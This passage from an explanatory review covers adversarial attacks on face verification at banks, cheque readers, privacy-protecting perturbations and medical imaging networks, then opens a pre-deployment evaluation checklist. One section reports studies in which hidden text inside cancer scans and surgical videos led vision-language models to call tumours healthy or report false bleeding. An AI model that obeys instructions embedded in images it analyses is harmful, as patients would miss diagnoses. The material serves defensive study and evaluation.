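A traffic-sign classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a bank's face recognition network can't, because new customers join every day. Instead, it turns each photograph into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network to give similar templates to photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones to photographs of different people.

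Face verification checks whether two photographs show the same person. A bank stores a template when a customer enrols, and at each later check the software compares it with the template of a new photograph. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) explains that many current systems scale every template to length 1 and compare templates by cosine similarity. The software multiplies the corresponding numbers in the two templates and adds up the products. The result is 1 for identical templates and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If it is above a threshold, the system declares a match.

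Real templates have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show how an attack works. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the account holder's stored template is (1, 0). The similarity is then the first number of the new template.

| New photograph | Template | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | Accepted |
| Account holder, with perturbation | (0.40, 0.92) | 0.40 | Rejected |
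| Fraudster | (0.20, 0.98) | 0.20 | Rejected |
| Fraudster, with perturbation | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | Accepted |

In an impersonation attack, the perturbation makes the fraudster match the account holder. In an evasion attack, which *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) calls dodging, the perturbation stops a person from matching their own template. An attacker who knows the network's weights can find either perturbation with the gradient methods used against classifiers. Evasion does little harm at a login, where the bank can ask for a password instead. It does more harm if the bank compares new applicants with photographs of known fraudsters.

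The threshold also determines the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. In *Breaking High Confidence*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) estimated that four open-source networks need thresholds between 0.52 and 0.55 for a false match rate of one in a million. A stricter threshold lowers this rate but rejects more genuine customers. Developers measure the false match rate on ordinary photographs, so a low rate is weak evidence that a system can resist a deliberate attack.

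Some systems search for a face among all enrolled customers instead of checking one claimed identity. If each comparison has a false match probability p, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among N customers is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If the probability of falsely matching a face to any one customer is one in a million, a search of a million customers has a 63% chance of at least one false match. A shop terminal that takes payment by face therefore needs something else to narrow the search, such as the customer's phone number.

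### Eyeglasses and phone screens in front of the camera

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues looked for a colour pattern on an eyeglass frame that would change a face recognition network's answer. They printed the frame, cut it out and attached it to an ordinary pair of glasses, according to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023). The network mistook one wearer for the film star Milla Jovovich, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reports. The team also impersonated people on a commercial system without knowing how it worked inside.

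Like stickers on a sign, the glasses' frame confines the perturbation to a small area that can stay in place as the camera's view changes. *Invisible Mask* (2018) objects that the glasses were conspicuous and that an attacker needed a new pair for each target. A later version used a generative model to make the pattern look more natural. *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts* (2022) reports that even in the least successful evasion attempt with such glasses, the network misidentified the wearer in 81% of video frames, but it also notes that the experiments were small.

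A phone screen can replace the printed frame. *From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five volunteers, who held a phone showing an adversarial patch near their mouths while a commercial face recognition camera tried to identify them. The team had no access to the camera's network, so it designed the patches on three public networks and relied on them transferring to the camera. The best patches prevented correct identification in 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for three older methods. The camera still recognised people who held up a black, white or randomly patterned screen, so covering part of the face does not explain the result. Five people are too few to show how well the attack would work on the public. It was also an evasion attack, which would not give a thief access to anyone's account.

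### Attacks on Amazon's face comparison service

Many companies buy face recognition from a cloud provider instead of training their own network. Amazon's service compares two photographs and returns a confidence score from 0 to 100. The default threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends 99 for law enforcement.

In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) created faces that matched a target person but looked like someone else, for example a person of another gender. They did not know the details of Amazon's network, but they could see its scores when it compared the target's photograph with 100 prepared faces. At the default threshold, up to 93.9% of the new faces in the main test both matched the target and had the intended appearance. At a threshold of 99, at most 13.7% did, and the paper presents this as its upper limit. However, its comparison with an earlier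 method, on a different collection of photographs, shows success rates of up to 41.0% at the same threshold.

The team also tried the method on three dating apps. Its members uploaded altered selfies as profile pictures, then passed the apps' live face checks and received verification badges. The live checks did not prevent this because a real person was in front of the camera and the altered picture was already on file. At a bank, the picture on file usually comes from an identity document. That picture is harder to replace if the bank reads it from the document's chip instead of from a photograph of the page.

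The 2025 paper also gives a rule for how many comparisons such an attack needs. Each score reveals how close the hidden template is to one known template. If templates have d numbers and the attacker has scores for k unrelated faces, the best reconstruction typically has a similarity of √(k/d) to the target. To pass a threshold τ, the attacker therefore needs

k ≥ d × τ².

For templates with 512 numbers, defeating a lenient threshold of 0.34 requires about 60 comparisons, and defeating a strict threshold of 0.54 requires about 150. By this rule, 100 comparisons would defeat only the lenient threshold.

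*Breaking High Confidence* (2026) describes an attack that overcame the strict threshold with 100 comparisons. The rule relies on templates being spread evenly in all directions, but real faces vary much more in some directions than in others, so well-chosen comparisons reveal more. The attack succeeded 92.8% to 96.9% of the time against Amazon's service at a threshold of 99, across three collections of photographs. It succeeded 32.6% to 89.3% of the time against three open-source networks with a false match rate of one in a million.

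These rates are for an attacker who can see similarity scores for the victim's enrolled face. A banking app can hide these scores, but an employee or contractor with access to the raw output might still see them. The researchers also sent image files directly to the service, so the attack did not have to get past a camera or a check for a live person.

Kim and colleagues also tested a network trained to stay accurate at stricter thresholds. The attack's success rate against it was 0.13%, compared with 85% to 89% against two ordinary networks of the same design. They did not adapt the attack to the defended network, so an adapted attack might succeed more often.

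Paik and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who sees only "accept" or "reject" and has 5 to 30 tries. Their attack uses a few artificial faces, called MasterFaces, that each match as many people as possible. The attacker pays for the same cloud service as the bank and studies it separately, which cost about $100 in the team's test. The table shows the share of people in two photograph collections whom the attack could impersonate on Amazon's service.

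| False match rate | Ordinary photographs, 5 tries | MasterFaces, 5 tries | Ordinary photographs, 30 tries | MasterFaces, 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.49–0.56% | 1.4–1.8% | 2.9–3.3% | 5.2–7.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.049–0.055% | 0.14–0.16% | 0.29–0.33% | 0.82–1.04% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.007–0.008% | 0.014–0.046% | 0.041–0.045% | 0.11–0.15% |

With a strict threshold and five tries, an attacker has almost no chance against one chosen person. The danger is greater if the attacker doesn't care whose account it is. At the rates in the bottom row, five tries on each of 100,000 accounts would succeed on 14 to 46 of them, compared with 7 or 8 for ordinary photographs. A bank therefore needs to limit attempts across accounts, for example by device, as well as on each account. The lowest rates are uncertain because 0.014% of the 10,572 faces in one collection is only one or two people.

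### What else a bank checks

To open a bank account remotely, a customer typically photographs an identity document, uses the phone to read the document's chip if there is one, and takes a selfie for comparison with the document's photograph. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) describes this process. The bank also runs a liveness check, software that judges whether a live person is in front of the camera. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) models remote account opening as a process in which an applicant must pass both the face comparison and the liveness check.

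Some liveness checks ask the applicant to make a gesture. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) tested randomly chosen gestures in 108 live sessions, some with genuine users and others with software that swapped faces in real time. The gestures improved detection overall, but the benefit varied between attacks, and some gestures helped little or not at all. The face swaps also took longer to pass, so a bank can treat a delay as another warning sign.

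A phone's motion sensors can also help detect a false video feed. A person who takes a selfie moves the phone slightly, and a false feed may not match the recorded movement. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* investigates whether a bank could use this check. It tested stand-ins for attacks, such as a stationary phone, and states that these tests are not a full evaluation under the European specification for false camera feeds.

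Transfer limits and human review reduce the damage if these checks fail. A low limit on a new account caps the loss from one false match, and a delay before the first large payment gives staff time to examine the application. A person comparing the two photographs may easily catch the artificial faces from the 2026 Amazon attack, because they don't look like their targets. Human review is less useful against a convincing deepfake, which looks like the victim.

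Banks also have to decide whether to trust a phone's face unlock. Speight's *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* reports that the British consumer organisation Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022 and opened 133 of them with a printed photograph. TechCentral.ie's *More and more phones with failing facial recognition* (2026) reports a similar result from another consumer group, which fooled 92 of 133 phones still on sale. Most UK banking apps don't accept these weak systems and require a fingerprint or PIN instead. A thief who unlocks the phone with a photograph can still read the owner's messages and emails, which may help the thief reset passwords.

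### Cheque and document readers

Banks also use networks to read the amounts on cheques that customers photograph with their phones. For *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020), Balkanski, Chase and colleagues licensed cheque-reading software from companies that supply most of the major US banks. The software converts each cheque image to pure black and white. An attacker therefore has to flip a pixel completely rather than change its brightness slightly, so the perturbation budget is the number of flipped pixels. The team's attack uses the software's confidence scores to choose which pixels to flip, and flips only those on the edges of pen strokes, where people are less likely to notice the changes.

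One network reads the cheque's amount in figures and another reads it in words. If the amounts differ, or if either network has low confidence, the software flags the cheque. An attacker who wants to turn $100 into $900 therefore has to make one network read "900" and the other "nine hundred". The team made the software misread amounts using changes they describe as unnoticeable, but the double check made this much harder. Tesseract, an open-source text reader, has no such cross-check, and flipping a single pixel often made it mistake one English word for another.

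The cheque experiment shows that an attacker can make two networks produce the same chosen error, but it is weaker evidence about fraud with real cheques. The attack alters individual pixels in an image file, whereas a customer photographs a paper cheque, so the changes would have to survive the camera and the conversion to black and white.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) adds the economic objection that criminals already forge cheques without fooling any network. A bank will reverse a payment more quickly if an employee sees that the amount on the cheque differs from the amount paid. An ordinary forgery shows the same false amount to the software and the employee, so it may be more attractive to a criminal.

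Some adversarial attacks on banks change transaction records or other data instead of images. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks*, list fraud detection, credit scoring and trading as targets of such attacks.

### The fraud on record

A criminal can also deceive a face check without an adversarial example. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (2026) distinguishes adversarial perturbations from spoofing, which uses physical objects such as masks or replayed videos, and from digital manipulation, which uses AI to create or alter a realistic face. A deepfake, which is a form of digital manipulation, looks like the victim to both people and software, while an adversarial example exploits a difference between what people see and what the network computes. Adversarial training is therefore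 not designed to stop deepfakes.

The best-known case in MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is the fraud against a Chinese tax authority. Two people set up a shell company and, from 2018, used false identities to issue tax invoices. They generated videos of their victims and fed them to the face check through a virtual camera, software that replaces the phone's real camera feed, according to PromptRiskDB's copy of the MITRE record, *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) files the case under "Adversarial Example" in its own *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), but nothing in the MITRE record indicates that the attackers added a perturbation.

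The size of the loss is also uncertain. According to AVID, the pair fraudulently collected $77 million. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* instead gives $76.2 million as the value of the false invoices, which is not necessarily the amount the pair earned from them.

In China, local government employees wore printed masks of their colleagues' faces to clock in for absent staff, according to OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). *Not All Challenges Are Equal* mentions a $25 million transfer that followed a video call with a deepfake of a company's finance chief, which fooled a person rather than a face recognition network. *The Living Dead Hacking Mobile Face Recognition SDK* (Wang, 2023) reports that two men deceived a local bank's face recognition in 2019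 and opened 76 false accounts, but its short summary does not describe their method.

ATLAS also contains research exercises. In one, MITRE's security team used a physical adversarial attack against a commercial face identification service, according to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*. In another, added in December 2025, the biometric company iProov used face-swap tools and a virtual camera to pass a remote identity check in a test environment, as Mitchell (2025) reports in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*. iProov sells identity checks, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to this threat.

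These cases suggest that masks, deepfakes and false camera feeds are a more pressing threat to banks than adversarial perturbations. The cases are too few to estimate each method's share of fraud, and a bank that finds a false account may never learn how the fraudster passed the check. However, criminals have little reason to design a perturbation if a good photograph of the victim and widely available software are enough.

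### Perturbations that protect privacy

A successful impersonation can expose a customer's address, statements and messages as well as their money. But the same weakness in face recognition can protect people from companies that use photographs collected from the internet to identify strangers. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey of ways to hide a person's identity from face recognition, treats Sharif and colleagues' eyeglasses as the foundation for later wearable methods.

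Shan and colleagues (2020) presented Fawkes, a program that adds small perturbations to people's photographs before they post them online. A company that trains a network on these photographs teaches it misleading features, so the network should fail to recognise an unaltered photograph of the same person. The team reported a 100% success rate against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. People had downloaded the program 500,000 times by April 2021.

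Cherepanova and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, argued that this test was too easy. Fawkes assumes that the company trains its network on each person's photographs, but a face search can use a network trained on other people and compare templates. The tests on commercial services also used a collection of only 50 images. And an investigator can look through a list of results, so a search may succeed even if the right person is in the top 50 but not first. LowKey therefore tries to change the templates of the posted photographs themselves.

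Suppose a person's real face has the template (1, 0), and a perturbation changes the template of their online photographs to (0.30, 0.95). A search with a new, unaltered photograph then gives a similarity of 0.30, below the threshold of 0.5. If the company later switches to a network that gives the same online photographs the template (0.90, 0.44), the similarity rises to 0.90 and the search finds the person.

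*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit et al., 2021) studied this problem with two versions of Fawkes and with LowKey. According to the paper on *Ulixes*, another privacy tool, the study showed that neither program keeps people anonymous if the company waits for better technology. The company can train a network to resist the perturbations or build a detector for altered photographs. Users can't change the perturbation in a picture once a company has a copy, but the company can search that copy again with every new network.

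Newer tools have not removed this disadvantage. *Adv-CPG* (2025) generates portraits that face recognition networks match to a different person. Two commercial services reported average confidence scores of about 77.5 and 63.0 out of 100 that the portraits showed the other person. These averages don't show how many portraits would pass a service's threshold, and the test can't show how well the portraits would work against later networks.

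Make-up, masks and projected light can protect a person from face recognition by a live camera, where the company has no old photograph to search again. But according to *Adversarial Camouflage*, make-up attacks have been hard to transfer to real conditions, and many other physical methods need special equipment or a separate design for each person.

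## Medical images and smart healthcare

Hospitals use neural networks for several tasks, and the task determines how much harm a wrong answer can do. In screening, a network looks for early signs of disease in people without symptoms. In triage, it decides which scans a doctor sees first. As a second reader, it marks suspicious areas on a scan that a radiologist also examines. In remote monitoring, it interprets data from a patient at home, such as a heart trace. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* deals with adversarial perturbations of heart traces, so vulnerability to adversarial examples is not limited to images.

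In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first image software that could make a diagnosis without a clinician (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, 2018). The software checks for eye disease caused by diabetes.

### Who could alter an image

A scanner sends its images to a picture archive (PACS), which passes them to radiologists' workstations. An employee or intruder who can reach the archive or its connections could alter an image before the diagnostic software receives it. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues intercepted and altered CT scans on a working hospital's network during a covert penetration test, a break-in that the hospital had authorised.

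Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, 2025) describe other ways an attacker could gain access to medical images. Hospitals receive scans from outside clinics, sometimes on unprotected discs, and may send images to an outside AI company. A malicious browser extension could alter the images they send. A doctor who submits an image to an insurer already has access to it and could alter it directly.

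Once attackers have access, their task is easier than on the road, because they can change the image file directly and hospitals take images with standard positioning and exposure.

### The billing-fraud argument

The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and one study estimated that medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011. Finlayson and colleagues argue that this money gives people inside the healthcare system a reason to attack image networks. They also published on the subject in *Science* in 2019.

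Insurers pay according to codes for diagnoses and procedures, and some doctors choose codes that pay more than the case justifies. Insurers respond by demanding proof, such as a particular test result. Finlayson and colleagues expected that insurers would eventually demand confirmation from a trusted network. A dishonest doctor could then collect payment for unnecessary treatment by making the network confirm the diagnosis.

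A dermatologist in Florida performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures and received a 22-year prison sentence. If an insurer had required a network to approve each operation, the dermatologist could have added perturbations to photographs of harmless moles to get the operations approved. Specialists often disagree about borderline cases, so a fraudster who altered only photographs of those cases would be hard to catch even if an expert reviewed them.

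An insurer could catch a doctor who submits a photograph of someone else's melanoma instead of perturbing the patient's own image. Skin photographs, X-rays and images of the retina are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so the insurer could compare each image with the patient's earlier ones and with everything the doctor has submitted before. A perturbed image keeps the patient's distinctive features, so it would pass both checks.

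Insurers and drug companies, like doctors, have a motive to alter medical images. An insurer could alter images of mild eye disease so that fewer patients qualify for surgery. A drug company could make tumours in a clinical trial appear to shrink. One study put the median revenue from a new cancer drug at up to $1.67 billion within four years of approval.

Access is a small obstacle for a doctor, who already has the image file and needs only the network's weights or a good substitute. Most successful medical networks start from one of a few designs already trained on ImageNet, which makes it easier to build a substitute whose adversarial examples transfer to the real network.

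The motive is the weaker part of the argument. As long as an insurer pays by billing code, changing a code is simpler than changing an image, and some doctors already bill the highest allowable amount more than 90% of the time. A perturbation is worth the effort only if the insurer requires a network's approval, accepts image files from the doctor and rarely asks a specialist to look at them. Finlayson and colleagues predicted that insurers would require such approval, but did not present it as existing practice.

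Insurers could also make the fraud much harder by having the camera send each image directly to a third party. The camera could instead store a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone altered a pixel. Neither measure would stop a doctor who sticks an adversarial patch on the lens, because the camera would then record the altered image as the original.

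An attacker would have more reason to use adversarial examples in drug trials. If a regulator let a network measure the tumours, a company could not simply report a false result, because the regulator could rerun the network on the images. Perturbed images would pass that check, though a radiologist who measured the tumours independently could still expose the false result.

### Attacks on X-rays and photographs

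Finlayson and colleagues tested whether such attacks are technically possible. They trained three ResNet-50 networks, one each to detect diabetic eye disease, a collapsed lung and melanoma. They attacked each network using PGD with a budget of ε = 0.02, and using a visible patch designed to work on any image. The table shows how many images each network classified correctly.

| Test | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
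|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Patch cut from an ordinary medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Each network chooses between only two labels, so an attacker who can cause an error can also choose the diagnosis. The ordinary patches did much less damage, so covering part of the image does not explain the adversarial patches' success. The black-box results probably overstate what an outsider could do, because the team built those attacks on a separately trained network of the same design.

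*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) found that medical networks can be even more vulnerable than networks for everyday photographs. It also found that the attacks are easy to detect, because altered images produce clearly different features inside the network. Simple detectors reached an AUC above 98%, meaning they would rate a randomly chosen altered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one over 98% of the time.

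A high AUC doesn't guarantee that a detector will be useful in a hospital. Suppose the detector catches 98% of altered images and raises a false alarm on 2% of normal ones. If one image in 10,000 is altered, only about one alarm in 200 will be genuine. An adaptive attack might also fool both the detector and the diagnostic network.

### Pathology slides and the choice of network

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which many laboratories now scan. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues compared two kinds of network on these scans. ResNet is a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and learns how even distant patches relate to one another.

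The team trained both models to distinguish three types of kidney cancer, using slides from 897 patients, and tested them on 249 patients from a hospital in Aachen. It then attacked the models with PGD at three strengths. The table shows the AUC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Budget ε | ResNet | Vision transformer | ResNet, adversarially trained | Vision transformer, adversarially trained |
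|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.951 | 0.932 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.944 | 0.922 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.932 | 0.906 |

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues concluded that developers should use vision transformers because they are inherently more robust. With ordinary training, the transformer did perform far better than ResNet under attack. But adversarially training ResNet helped more than switching to the transformer did, and it lowered ResNet's AUC on unaltered slides by only 0.006.

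The perturbation budgets were also extremely small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.0015 is less than half of the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file. A real attacker could make much larger changes without anyone noticing. The one doctor in a visibility test began to notice the noise only at about 0.13 to 0.19. At ε = 0.1, PGD succeeded on 64.0% of image sections with the normally trained ResNet and 60.9% with the transformer, so the transformer's advantage almost disappeared.

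Wang, Yang and colleagues confirmed in June 2026 that transformers are vulnerable to larger changes (*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*). They attacked foundation models, large networks that developers train on huge numbers of slides and then adapt to particular tasks. The team computed a single noise pattern on one model, UNI2-h, in about 13 minutes and added it to every test image. No pixel value changed by more than 20, presumably out of 255. That limit is about fifty times the largest one in the table.

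The pattern reduced UNI2-h's accuracy in recognising nine kinds of tissue from 97.4% to 12.3%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. It also reduced the accuracy of models that the team had not used to design it, from 97.2% to 25.5% for Virchow2 and from 96.4% to 48.7% for Prov-GigaPath. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

The effect on complete diagnoses was much smaller. Wang and colleagues made a similar pattern for SlideChat, a model that answers questions about whole slides. The pattern lowered its overall accuracy from 54.2% to 49.1%. The drop was larger for some questions. Accuracy in predicting whether a tumour has oestrogen receptors, which affects the choice of breast cancer treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%.

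Blurring the images largely stopped the original attack but also removed detail that pathologists need. The team then included the blur in the search for a new pattern, and accuracy dropped sharply again. A published defence that adds trained components to the model lowered Prov-GigaPath's accuracy under attack from 48.7% to 10.0%.

Wang and colleagues also trained a detector that recognised 99.78% of altered image sections and 99.52% of clean ones. At that rate, a clean slide divided into 1,000 sections would produce about five false alarms. When the detector raises an alarm, the team recommends scanning the glass slide again. If the new scan is clean, someone probably altered the digital copy. If the alarm returns, the laboratory can check whether the fault is in the scanner or the patient's slide by scanning a slide known to be clean.

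### Forged scans and ordinary differences between hospitals

Mirsky and colleagues forged CT scans by using a generative adversarial network (GAN) to add or remove lung tumours. A GAN consists of one network that produces fake images and another that is trained to recognise them. Despite its name, it does not necessarily produce adversarial examples. The forgeries deceived three radiologists and diagnostic software. Even after learning about the tampering, the radiologists misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumours and 87% of those with removed tumours, according to *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021).

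In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues tested a diagnostic network and radiologists on forged mammograms. They used 4,346 mammograms from 1,284 women and trained GANs to insert or remove cancerous tissue. The network had correctly classified 363 of the original test images, but it gave the opposite answer for 251 (69.1%) of the forged versions. Removing a cancer changed the network's answer in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting one changed it in 209 of 319. Even on the unaltered images, the network missed 30 of the 74 cancers.

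Many of the network's answers were arguably correct for the images it received, although Zhou and colleagues call these images adversarial. If a GAN removes every sign of a tumour, "no cancer" is an accurate reading of the altered image. Adversarial training can't correct this, because the evidence is missing from the image. A hash stored by the scanner could reveal the change.

Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were real or fake. Half were forgeries. Between two rounds, the radiologists studied 100 pairs of real and forged images.

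| Experience | Fakes recognised, before study | Fakes recognised, after study | Real images recognised, before study | Real images recognised, after study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Studying the pairs helped two of the radiologists to recognise fakes, but one of them then judged about half of the real images to be fake or was unsure about them. The radiologists were not asked for a diagnosis, so the test does not show how many patients they would have misdiagnosed. They also saw the images at reduced resolution. In a clinic, they could compare an image with the patient's history and earlier scans.

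Researchers disagree about which kind of manipulation is more likely. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) argues for small perturbations, because they always leave the image looking realistic. Zhou and colleagues consider forgeries more dangerous, because a perturbed image of a healthy breast still looks healthy to a radiologist, who will notice that the software's cancer diagnosis makes no sense. A perturbation is enough if the software works alone, but deceiving a radiologist as well requires a forgery.

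Even without an attacker, images differ between hospitals because scanners produce different contrast and sharpness and laboratories stain tissue differently. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues therefore adjusted the colours of all their slides to a common standard. Before using a network, a hospital can measure the effect of these differences by running it on old scans with known diagnoses. It can also compare the network with its own doctors on poor-quality images. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* describes such a test, in which ten radiologists read 720 mammogram exams blurred to different degrees. Like tests with random noise, these checks do not measure resistance to an attacker.

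### Instructions hidden in medical images

Vision-language models in medicine can mistake text in an image for an instruction, like the experimental driving models that obey written signs. Exploiting this is called prompt injection. Clusmann and colleagues tested it with 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. They added text telling the model to describe the organ but say it looked healthy. Some of the text was tiny or almost the same colour as the background. The table shows how often each model failed to report the cancer.

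| Model | Without hidden instructions | With hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attacker did not need to know the models' weights or do any calculations. Telling the models to behave ethically reduced the attack's success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but did not protect the others. Neither did having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for signs of manipulation. All four models missed many cancers even without an attack, so none was ready to diagnose patients on its own. They are also at least two years old, and the rates may differ for current models.

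*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, a July 2026 study by Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, extended the test to video, using 100 clips from operations and other procedures. The models had to recognise things such as bleeding, polyps or forgotten surgical items. When misleading text appeared throughout the clip, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. Text in only part of a clip usually reduced accuracy less.

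The attack could cause false alarms as well as hide real problems. When text falsely reported bleeding in ten clips, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 70% to 3%. Text that looked like ordinary device information also misled some models. It reduced GPT-o4-mini-high's recognition of bleeding from 80% of tests to 50%, as much as a conspicuous message did. A surgeon watching the same screen would probably see heavy bleeding anyway, but might rely more on the software to count the sponges and needles left in the patient.

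### Known cases and the doctor's review

None of these studies describes a criminal using an adversarial example on a real patient's images. In the closest case, Mirsky and colleagues altered scans on a working hospital network, but this was an authorised test. *Developing Future Human-Centered Smart Cities* (2020), by Ahmad, Maabreh and colleagues, lists fatal car crashes and a harmless mole that a network diagnosed as malignant, but it mentions no patient or hospital in the mole's case. In 2021, *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* noted that such attacks had so far interested mainly computer scientists.

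Criminals break into hospital systems, but they have easier ways to make money there than by altering scans. Zhang and colleagues note that ransomware and similar attacks expose millions of patient records each year. An altered scan might also go unnoticed, because a missed tumour looks like an ordinary diagnostic error unless someone compares the file with the original.

A doctor's review protects patients well against small perturbations if the doctor examines the image before relying on the software's answer, because these perturbations leave the tumour visible. Review also protects well against hidden instructions, unless the doctor reads only the model's report. Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people check highly critical decisions, but they also describe hospital staff as stressed and overworked.

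The protection disappears if the software decides which scans doctors see. Suppose a screening programme lets a network clear half of the scans, and radiologists recheck a random 5% of those. If an attacker hides one patient's cancer from the network, the chance that a radiologist sees the scan is 5%. If a fraudster needs 50 altered images, the chance that at least one is rechecked is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Random checks are therefore much better at exposing repeated fraud than at protecting a single targeted patient.

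Doctors also can't check some predictions by looking at the image. A pathologist can confirm a tumour's type from the slide, but not a network's forecast of how the patient will respond to a drug. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues point out that an error in such a forecast becomes apparent only later, when the patient may already have received the wrong treatment.

Forged scans are hard for a doctor to catch. If someone adds a tumour to a scan, a biopsy will usually reveal the mistake before cancer treatment begins, although the patient still undergoes an unnecessary procedure. If someone erases a real tumour from the scan, the doctor has no reason to order a biopsy, and the cancer may keep growing until the patient develops symptoms or has another scan.

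## What an evaluation before deployment should include

No single test can show that a car's sign reader is safe to release, so an evaluation has to combine several. The nine steps below put most of the cheap tests first, so that obvious faults show up before anyone hires a test track.

The example throughout is an imaginary driverless shuttle that carries passengers around a town at up to 50 km/h, with nobody on board who can take over. A camera and a neural network read stop signs and speed limits, a map stores where the signs should be, and LiDAR detects obstacles.

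### Step 1: a threat model tied to a harm

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a claim of robustness has to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because otherwise it is often either untestable or trivially false.

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) link attacks to harm by combining two analyses from existing car standards. The safety analysis rates how badly a fault could injure people, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether a driver could prevent the harm. The security analysis rates an attack's impact and feasibility. For example, a sticker on a vehicle could make the network classify the road as empty. They rate the impact of this attack as high, its feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle,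 and the resulting risk as high. These ratings are judgements, so a manufacturer should record the reasons for its own ratings.

For the shuttle, this step produces a list of attacks and their consequences:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers hide a stop sign | Access to the sign, a printer and a similar network | The shuttle enters a junction and hits crossing traffic |
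| A poster shows a false stop sign | A place beside the road, a printer and a similar network | The shuttle brakes suddenly and a car hits it from behind |
| Tape turns a 30 limit into an 80 | Access to the sign and a strip of tape | The shuttle drives at 50 km/h in a 30 km/h zone |

Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, also consider an attacker who breaks into the manufacturer's servers and alters images across a whole fleet. Such an attack could do much more harm than one altered sign, and ordinary computer security has to prevent it.

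Stickers can change an image far more than a leaderboard's perturbation budget allows, but developers often treat that budget as a limit on what an attacker can do. Developers may also rely on secrecy, but Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. They accept a secret as protection only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot discover it by querying the system. A network's weights fail the first condition, because replacing them means training and testing a new network.

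### Step 2: clean, corrupted and rare signs

A corruption is damage to an image that no attacker caused, such as blur, rain or sensor noise. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) tested two classifiers for German traffic signs against many kinds of change, and counted an image as robust only if the classifier got every tested version of it right.

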